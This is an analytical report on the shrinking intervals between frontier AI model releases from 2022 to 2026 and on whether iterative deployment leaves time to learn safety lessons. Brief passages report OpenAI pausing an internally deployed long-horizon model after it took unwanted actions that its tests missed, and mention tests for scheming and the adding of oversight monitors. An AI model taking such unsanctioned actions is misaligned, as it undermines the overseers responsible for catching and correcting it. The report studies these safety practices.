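# The shrinking time between frontier AI releases, 2022 to 2026, and what can be learned in it

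## What iterative deployment promises and why it needs time

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it appears. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to these models through chat applications like ChatGPT and through programming interfaces (APIs) that let other firms build them into their own software. A frontier model release happens when one of these companies makes a new model available to the public. Companies give major upgrades a new number, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5, and put out smaller updates in between, known as point releases, such as GPT-5.1.

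Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in steps so that the lessons of one step shape the next. OpenAI in particular presents it as a safety method. The reasoning is that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a model, so a developer learns more by releasing a moderately capable model than by working in private until a much stronger one is ready. Gradual releases also let the public get used to the technology. Both the learning and the adjustment take time. Someone has to notice what went wrong with one model, work out why, and change something before its successor arrives, and users, employers and legislatures need a while to adapt. The release interval, meaning the number of days between one major release and the next, limits the time for both, and it shortened between late 2022 and 2026.

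### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then trains it further to behave as people want (post-training), and then tests it. In an entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies describe their safety practices, OpenAI wrote that it red-teams the model after post-training, meaning that testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. OpenAI also measures whether the model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks or act autonomously, and it adds monitoring and enforcement to the product.

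Before a model is released to the public, the company's own staff often use it for programming and research, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, lists the company's safeguards in the order research, internal deployment, external deployment, and then incident response and disclosure. Outside testing does not always come before internal use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, asked companies for its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) whether outside safety tests had finished before or after broad internal deployment. One answered that all outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber offense had come first, and another that outside testing finished afterwards. A model can therefore be widely used inside a company, and can fail there, well before its release.

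On release day the developer usually publishes a system card, which reports the safety tests it ran on the model and their results. The card draws on a safety framework, the company's own rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares several companies' frameworks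 and finds recurring commitments on when to run evaluations, when to halt development and how often to revise the rules.

Some of this is now law. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more. The capabilities reported in a system card are therefore a minimum, and evidence about how people actually use the model starts to accumulate on the day the card is published.

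### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a version of this approach before ChatGPT existed. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version and, over nine months, three larger ones. It called this staged release, and said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next.

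| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern about fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing |
| May | 355 million | Other groups could already train similar models; partners received the larger versions for study |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers 72% found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles; automatic detectors reached only the low to mid 90s in percent accuracy |
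| November | 1.5 billion | Extremist groups could adapt the model for propaganda; no strong evidence of actual misuse |

The method worked as intended between August and November. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change the plan. Cornell researchers then asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size on a ten-point scale. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

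The experiment also had limits. OpenAI had already trained the full model by February, so the lessons could affect whether and when it published the model but not how it built it. OpenAI also did not control how fast others moved. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway to give the field a complete test case. It also admitted that it could not know of every threat, which weakens the finding of no misuse. Along with the models, it published a "model card" describing their known biases, a forerunner of the system card.

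### How OpenAI has argued for it since

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers use its models through an API. About two years later, the company wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it feared most.

The claim about society became prominent in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published that February, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time" to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. Releasing weaker systems along the way would also reduce the number of situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. OpenAI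 added that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* said that society "must have time to update and adjust", that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety before release, and that future systems might need longer.

In March 2025 OpenAI restated the argument and reinterpreted its earlier caution with GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, the only way to prepare would be to treat today's weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current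 one. The passage exists in more than one wording. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and co-signed the 2019 announcement. He praised most of the 2025 post but accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of it rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He was more worried that, with the new version, OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof for later decisions, under which anyone who wants to delay a release needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and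 the company otherwise keeps shipping. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems."

The 2019 documents support Brundage on the history. OpenAI's stated reasons were disinformation, impersonation and spam, and the announcement did not mention AGI. It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive. Jack Clark, who also signed the announcement, reflected in 2024 on how hard it is to predict the timing, scale and severity of harms, in remarks that the programmer Simon Willison discussed on his blog. That difficulty counts against confident warnings, but it is also the reason for releasing in stages, which lets a company observe harms it could not predict.

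Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected at the time to iterative deployment itself, telling Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* observed that learning from released products also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

OpenAI's tone had changed by September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the speed of progress "calls for extreme caution". Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* proposed an organization through which the world could slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and society's resilience could keep up. OpenAI did not withdraw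 its case for iterative deployment in these statements, but it conceded that the steps can come too fast for it to work.

### The learning cycle

The time condition is explicit in one version of OpenAI's safety standards, which ConductAtlas' *Iterative Deployment as Safety Methodology*, an archive of company policies, captured on May 12, 2026. Incremental deployment, it reads, lets the company learn from real use and make improvements "before more powerful models are released." For that to happen, five steps have to finish in order:

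1. Release. A company gives people access to a model. They may be the whole public, a small group of outsiders or its own staff.
2. Observe. Users, researchers or monitoring software come across behavior that the tests missed.
3. Analyze. Engineers reconstruct what happened and look for the cause.
4. Fix, or write new tests. The company retrains the model, adds a safeguard, or turns the failure into an evaluation that later models must pass.
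5. Apply the result to the next model.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes one full cycle. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, and it paused access after the model took unwanted actions that none of the existing tests had caught. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. It then replayed some of the earlier situations to check the safeguards before restoring limited access. OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment." The episode is good evidence that the cycle can work when few people have access and the company can pause it. It is weaker evidence about a public release, where millions of people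 may already depend on the model and the next one has a launch date.

How much of the cycle fits between two releases depends on three durations. The evaluation window is the time testers have with a model before its release, when they run the tests prompted by earlier failures. Incident-analysis time runs from the start of a failure to a published account of its causes. Adaptation time is how long users, companies, cybersecurity defenders and lawmakers need to adjust to a new capability. A developer can shorten testing and analysis with more staff or better automation, but it has little control over how fast a school district or a parliament adapts.

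### The arithmetic

Suppose a company releases a model every I days and needs L days after the first sign of a problem to release a model that reflects the lesson. On average, it will release L/I models before one reflects the lesson.

In an invented example, L is 120 days. The company needs 20 days to notice the problem, 40 to find the cause, and 30 to write new tests and retrain, and testers then spend 30 days with the new model. With a release every 180 days, L/I is 120/180, or about 0.67. If the problem appears on release day, the lesson is ready on day 120, in time for the next model on day 180. If the problem appears at a random point between two releases, there is a two-in-three chance that one model goes out without the lesson and a one-in-three chance that none does.

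With a release every 50 days and engineers working as fast as before, L/I is 120/50, or 2.4. A problem visible on release day now stays uncorrected in the models released on days 50 and 100, and the day 150 model is the first that can include the fix. If the problem appears at a random point, two releases come out before the fix is ready 60% of the time, and three do 40% of the time. To bring the average number of releases without the fix back below one, the engineers would have to finish the whole cycle in under 50 days.

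The ratio also improves when a company does worse work. If it halves the 30 days of testing, L falls to 105 and the average from 2.4 to 2.1, but testers have less chance of finding out whether the fix held. A low L/I is therefore a good sign only if the company didn't achieve it by shortening the evaluation window.

The same division applies to adaptation, but the interval must be the time between releases across the whole industry, because a school has to cope with every company's models. If a school needs a year to rewrite its examination rules, about two models will come out in that time if there is a release every 180 days, and about seven if there is one every 50 days.

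This formula leaves out, among other things, the fact that cycles run in parallel. One team can analyze a failure in the spring model while another retrains the summer model using a lesson from the winter. Lessons may then reach models as often as before, but each would arrive a few releases late. A shorter interval can even help, because users find a model's faults sooner when it is released sooner.

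The size of each step also matters. If capability rises at a steady rate, models gain as much in 120 days through one large release as through several small ones, but small steps make it easier to tell which change caused a new fault. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that this described OpenAI, because some of its new systems could differ significantly from what it had deployed before. Judging whether frequent releases are small steps therefore requires comparing the models as well as their release dates.

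Lastly, L/I gives every lesson the same weight. Two releases that still misjudge the tone of a business letter do little harm, but if they still help an attacker break into a hospital's network, they could do damage that no later model can undo. For a fault like that, even an average of 0.67 is too high.

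## Release dates and intervals from late 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, 104 days later. Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released two or three notable models. Between July and November 2026 each released at least five. The published counts all show a shorter release interval than in 2023, but their estimates for 2026 range from a day and a half to more than two months because they cover different companies and kinds of model.

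### The record

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT (Nov 30) | none | none |
| Jan–Jun 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar 14) | Claude 1 (Mar 14) | PaLM 2 (May 17) |
| Jul–Dec 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (Nov) | Claude 2 (Jul 11), Claude 2.1 (Nov 21) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (Dec 13) |
| Jan–Jun 2024 | GPT-4o (May 13) | Claude 3 Opus (Feb 29), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 14) |
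| Jul–Dec 2024 | o1-preview (Sep 12), o1 (Dec 17) | none with a new number | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 11) |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o3 (Apr 16) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 22) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 31) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
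| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 23) | Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Sonnet 4.6 (Feb 17), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (Jun 9), Sonnet 5 (Jun 30) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19) |
| Jul–Nov 2026 | GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6 Sol (Sep 22), GPT-6.1 Sol (Sep 29), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (Nov 17) | Opus 5 (Jul 24), Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (Sep 22), Sonnet 5.5 (Sep 28), Fable 5.2 (Nov 9) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (Jul 21), 3.7 Flash (Aug 13), 3.8 Flash (early Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (Oct 13), Carbon (Nov 10), Neon (Nov 18) |

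The list covers the companies' main general-purpose models. It leaves out small models, image and voice models, updates that kept the old name, "Pro" variants that run the same model for longer, and models that only approved customers can use. It includes models from Google's faster and cheaper Flash line only where their version number was higher than that of Google's largest model.

Most dates up to August 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Later dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google's announcements. These dates can be unreliable. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but released it 117 days later. Epoch AI dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 25, 2024. The only evidence for Gemini 3.8 Flash's release is The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), which puts it in the same 72 hours as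 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. An error of a few days hardly affects a yearly average, but it can greatly change a single interval.

Staged access, in which a company gives a model to a limited group before everyone else, also makes release dates harder to pin down. Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and it went first to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). He announced general access 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The release date of GPT-6 Astra is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI's changelog dates it to September 3, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a launch to customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's program for approved cybersecurity defenders, with broad availability to follow.

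Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Neon all came out within ten days in the middle of November 2026. EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026) lists a third Google model from that month, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Early December was quieter. FORSMILE's Japanese weekly roundup *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) lists a new Google voice model for the week of November 30 but no new flagship from any of the three developers.

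### What counts as a release

OpenAI's changelog and the GPT-6.2 launch support at least four answers to how long the company took to follow up GPT-6 Astra in the 75 days between September 3 and November 17, 2026.

| Counting rule | Releases after GPT-6 Astra | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model only | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days |
| Plus the mid-priced Sol models | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 | 25 days |
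| Plus the other general models | as above, with GPT-6.1 Terra (Oct 26) | 19 days |
| Plus restricted models | as above, with GPT-6 Rosalind (Oct 30) and GPT-6 Cyber (Nov 5) | 12.5 days |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, the smallest GPT-6 model, on the same day as GPT-6 Sol, so the third rule counts them as one release. OpenAI gives Rosalind, which is for biology research, and Cyber, which is for security testing, only to organizations it has approved.

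Which releases to count depends on the question. A software company that has to check its product against every new model cares about all general releases. Someone asking whether safety testers can keep up with new capabilities should look mainly at the largest models, because a cheaper model usually repeats what a larger one could already do. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) made that point about late September, when Anthropic and OpenAI released five models in eight days. Most were mid-tier or cheaper versions, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work at a lower price.

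Restricted models are harder to place on a release timeline. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organizations that apply for access. Counting both would count one model twice, but counting only public releases can miss a dangerous capability that some customers already have.

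Version numbers don't reliably show how much a model improved either, since companies choose them freely. In October 2024 Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet without renaming it, and its score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rose by 4.3 points. The index assigns 130 to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the gain was about a fifth of the distance between them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points lower than GPT-5.

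Most of the acceleration disappears when only whole generations are counted. OpenAI took 877 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 392 to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic took 448 days from Claude 3 to Claude 4 and 383 from Claude 4 to Fable 5. Google released the first models of successive Gemini generations 364, 342 and 329 days apart. By this measure only OpenAI has sped up by much, and all three companies now release a new generation about once a year.

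### What the published counts found

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) has the most detailed count of companies' releases. It covers 67 flagship text and reasoning models that seven companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) released between March 14, 2023, and July 16, 2026. It leaves out image, video and embedding models and counts a family launched on one day as a single release.

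| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases, seven companies | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 |
| Average gap, seven companies | 38 days | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Average gap, OpenAI | not given | 103 | 52 | 35 |
| Average gap, Anthropic | not given | 116 | 55 | 29 |

Segreto warns that the industry figure is largely a composition effect, meaning that it depends on which companies are counted. If seven companies each release a model every 50 days, the industry averages one release about every seven days. When he added four more Chinese and European companies, the gaps shrank further. This effect explains why the industry's gap is so much shorter than any single company's, but it explains less of the trend. From 2024 to 2026 the industry gap fell by a factor of 3.6, OpenAI's by 2.9 and Anthropic's by 4.0, so the two leaders sped up about as much as the industry did.

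Segreto counts a broad range of models as flagships. Anthropic's six releases from Opus 4.6 on February 5 to Sonnet 5 on June 30 were 29 days apart on average, which matches his 2026 figure exactly, but two of the six are mid-priced Sonnet models. His 2025 figure of 55 days matches Anthropic's dates only if Haiku 4.5, its small model, also counts. Anthropic's largest models alone were 41 days apart on average in early 2026. OpenAI's four main releases between February and July 2026 were 51 days apart on average, so Segreto's 35 days must include some smaller releases.

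SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) used a stricter rule to test an idea from Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI. He had suggested that if AI was helping to improve AI, companies with such AI would release models faster and the others would fall behind. SwiftAlerts counted major releases from five companies between early 2023 and June 2026, and found 13 from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI, 8 from Google, 7 from Meta and 5 from DeepSeek. In the latest four quarters, Anthropic made 6 releases, about three times its earlier rate, and OpenAI made 5, more than double its earlier rate. DeepSeek was steady at 2 a year. Google's rate had been flat before it rose to 4 in the spring of 2026, and Meta's was 0.

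Six releases a year is one every 61 days, twice Segreto's interval for the same company. Most of the difference arises because SwiftAlerts left out point releases and minor checkpoints to avoid rewarding "version-number inflation". It applied this rule inconsistently, since it counted GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Neither count includes a frontier model from Meta after Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, with a score of 152.6, two points below Google's best model at the time. Leaving it out was therefore either a judgment about what counts as frontier or an oversight.

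新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) compares years using only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined interval between flagship releases fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026. Ten Chinese developers also released at least 28 flagships between January and September 22, 2026. With those included, a new flagship appeared roughly every six days.

In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) found no acceleration in model releases from November 2025 to August 2026. Major companies released about 20 models a month over that period, according to the catalog of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. This is compatible with Segreto's finding because Tunguz counted models of every size, and his record starts after most of the shortening that Segreto measured. Tunguz also found a median gap of about 3.5 months between jumps of three points or more in the best score on Artificial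 Analysis's index. By this measure, people had far longer to adjust between large advances than between launches.

### Intervals between the largest models

The releases most relevant to safety testing are those of each company's main or largest public model. Below are OpenAI's main numbered releases since GPT-5, with ECI scores where Epoch AI's data include them.

| OpenAI model | Release date | Days since previous | ECI | Change |
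|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | 98 | 149.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | 28 | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 56 | 156.2 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 28 | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 49 | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9, 2026 | 77 | 161.1 | +2.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 56 | | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | 75 | | |

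The seven intervals from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra averaged 56 days, for a total of 392. Each is a multiple of seven days because OpenAI released all of these models on a Thursday. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) both date GPT-6.2 to November 17, which raises the average to 58. The first four of the resulting eight intervals averaged 52.5 days and the last four 64. OpenAI's largest models therefore did not come faster in 2026, and if anything came a little more slowly. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, Constellation Research remarked that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace.

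The intervals shortened earlier. OpenAI's releases averaged 213 days apart from GPT-4 through GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, then 90 days apart from GPT-4o through o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 to GPT-5.

Anthropic's largest public model was an Opus until June 2026 and has been a Fable since.

| Anthropic model | Release date | Days since previous | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | | 144.4 | |
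| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | 111 | 150.0 | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 73 | 155.0 | +5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 70 | 155.9 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | 157.7 | +1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 12 | 162.5 | +4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | 84 | | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nov 9, 2026 | 69 | | |

The seven intervals average 66 days. They got steadily shorter until June, then lengthened again. The 12-day interval is so short partly because Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside its Opus line, not as a replacement for it. Fable 5 was the first model that Anthropic described as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use. Anthropic suspended access to it three days after launch and restored access on July 1. If Fable 5 is dated from July 1, the intervals before and after it become 34 and 62 days.

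Anthropic also kept releasing Opus models. With Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 included, the average interval from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2 is 33 days, compared with 74 days for the previous four intervals. Under Segreto's broader rule, Anthropic's releases kept getting closer together after his count ended, with an average interval of 29 days in the first half of 2026 and 22 days from the end of June to November 9. Anthropic's release rate therefore rose through 2026, but much of the increase came from models less capable than its best one.

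Google has the least regular release schedule of the three. Gemini 3 Pro came 232 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro came 93 days after that, and Gemini 4 Argon became generally available another 236 days later. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next model 28 days after Argon. During the 236-day interval, Google released four models in its cheaper Flash line, and the third, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 on the ECI, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 154.6. Counting only the largest models would show no releases in those eight months and miss this improvement.

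OpenAI's and Anthropic's series and Google's Pro models, Argon and Carbon were released on 20 separate days between August 5, 2025, and November 17, 2026, or one every 25 days on average. These days were unevenly spread. OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day on February 5, 2026, and again on September 22, when Campbell (2026) noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* that the companies were supposed to be slowing down.

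In the invented example above, a lesson took 120 days to reach a new model. At OpenAI's average interval of 58 days, about two more of its main models would come out before one reflected the lesson. If another company has to make the same correction, the relevant interval is the industry's, and nearly five models would come out in that time.

If it continued, Segreto's industry trend would reach one new model a day around 2029 or 2030, but he calls this extrapolation "a trap". 新智元 quotes Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicting that rate for early 2027. Extrapolating each company's trend separately, Segreto gets 2031 for Anthropic, 2033 for OpenAI, and either 2029 or never for Google, depending on which of Google's years he extends. Since he wrote, the intervals between OpenAI's main models have stayed between 56 and 75 days.

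### How large each step is

Frequent releases suit iterative deployment if each is a small step, as Robert Trager argued. The ECI gives a rough measure of the steps.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next longest lead was that of OpenAI's o1, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, so people who wanted to study the most capable model typically had that long before another replaced it.

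The most useful period for measuring steps starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Between o1-mini on September 12, 2024, and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, 12 models set a new ECI record, or one every 53 days over 635 days. The score rose from 136.6 to 162.5, so the average step was 2.2 points, about a tenth of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

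The largest of the 12 steps was 6.0 points, from o1-mini to o1, while GPT-5 Pro improved on GPT-5 by only 0.3. Some of the smallest records may not be real, because each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). In another version of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead of Fable 5, so there is no June record.

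The size of each gain also has little to do with the length of the interval before it. OpenAI gained nothing on the index in the 98 days before GPT-5.1, then gained 3.7 points in the next 28 days. Anthropic's shortest interval, the 12 days between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, brought one of its largest gains. Testers who had just finished with Opus 4.8 had to deal with a model nearly five points stronger.

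Capability also rose faster overall. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines through the record-setting models with and without such reasoning, and found that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. With a release every 56 days, each model would add 0.9 points at the slower rate and 2.1 at the faster one.

Frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this. If research improved at a constant rate but companies switched from yearly to monthly releases, a chart of the best model so far would at first stay flat for long stretches while unreleased work advanced. After the switch, the chart would track the frontier closely, and the catching up would look like extra progress. To remove this effect, Epoch AI replaced the flat stretches with straight lines between successive records, and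 it also ran the analysis on named major releases only. The result held, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast on three of its four measures.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming problems, which companies can train models on intensively because computers can check the answers. The speedup may be smaller for work that is harder to check.

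Epoch AI's list ends in mid-August 2026, when Fable 5 had held the record for 65 days. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both came out in July but did not beat it. The best score was two points below the fitted trend but within the range Epoch AI considered likely.

There is less evidence on the autumn models, but it suggests at least one large improvement. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of new puzzle levels that people can solve completely. According to 新智元, the best model in March, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% with added software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra looks more like a small improvement with a large price cut. Rojas reported that OpenAI told customers the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

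### Why releases became more frequent

Intervals shrank partly because companies changed how they package improvements. Segreto argues that they used to save improvements for an annual flagship and then began shipping them as they were ready. OpenAI made six point releases between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic made five between Opus 4 and Fable 5. Segreto notes that a company can make this change only once, so the next halving would need another cause, such as faster training. His argument fits OpenAI's record well. The interval between its releases fell sharply until late 2025, when it began issuing a point release every month or two, and then stopped falling.

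A second cause is further training of an existing model. Pre-training is slow and expensive, and a company does it once per base model. The company can then repeat post-training on the same base, with new data or more computation, and release a new version whenever tests show enough improvement. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, became a much larger part of post-training at about the time the first reasoning models appeared.

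Developers seldom disclose which of their models share a base, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the point releases were made this way, though release dates offer some evidence. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol. No company pre-trains and tests a frontier model in a week, so OpenAI must have worked on the two at the same time or continued training one to get the other. The interval between two releases therefore does not measure how long the second model took to make.

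New base models may not take very long either. 新智元 reported that Google began pre-training Gemini 4 in July 2026. If that is right, outside partners had the first model two to three months after pre-training began.

Companies can also make small models from large ones by distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. OpenAI's changelog describes one of its voice models, GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, as distilled. Distillation helps explain how one large training run can lead to a family of products, although OpenAI does not say whether it distilled GPT-6 Sol or Luna from GPT-6 Astra.

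AI agents now also do part of the research. OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's work, according to 新智元. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computation for agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. 新智元 also reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude could independently lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August.

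These figures measure effort more than results. OpenAI's sentence is about effort, although Kahn's article describes the ratio as three days of research "output". An agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that produces no useful result. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Researchers rarely handed over high-level planning, and people decided which systems to scale, pause or release.

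Even very productive agents shorten only the parts of the cycle they work on. In a hypothetical example, a company takes 100 days to make a new model, spending 40 on writing code and running experiments and 60 on training runs, safety tests and decisions. Agents that triple the speed of the first part reduce the total to about 73 days. If agents later eliminate those 40 days, 60 remain. Any further reduction has to come from training, testing or deciding, so the temptation to cut the evaluation window grows as the research gets faster.

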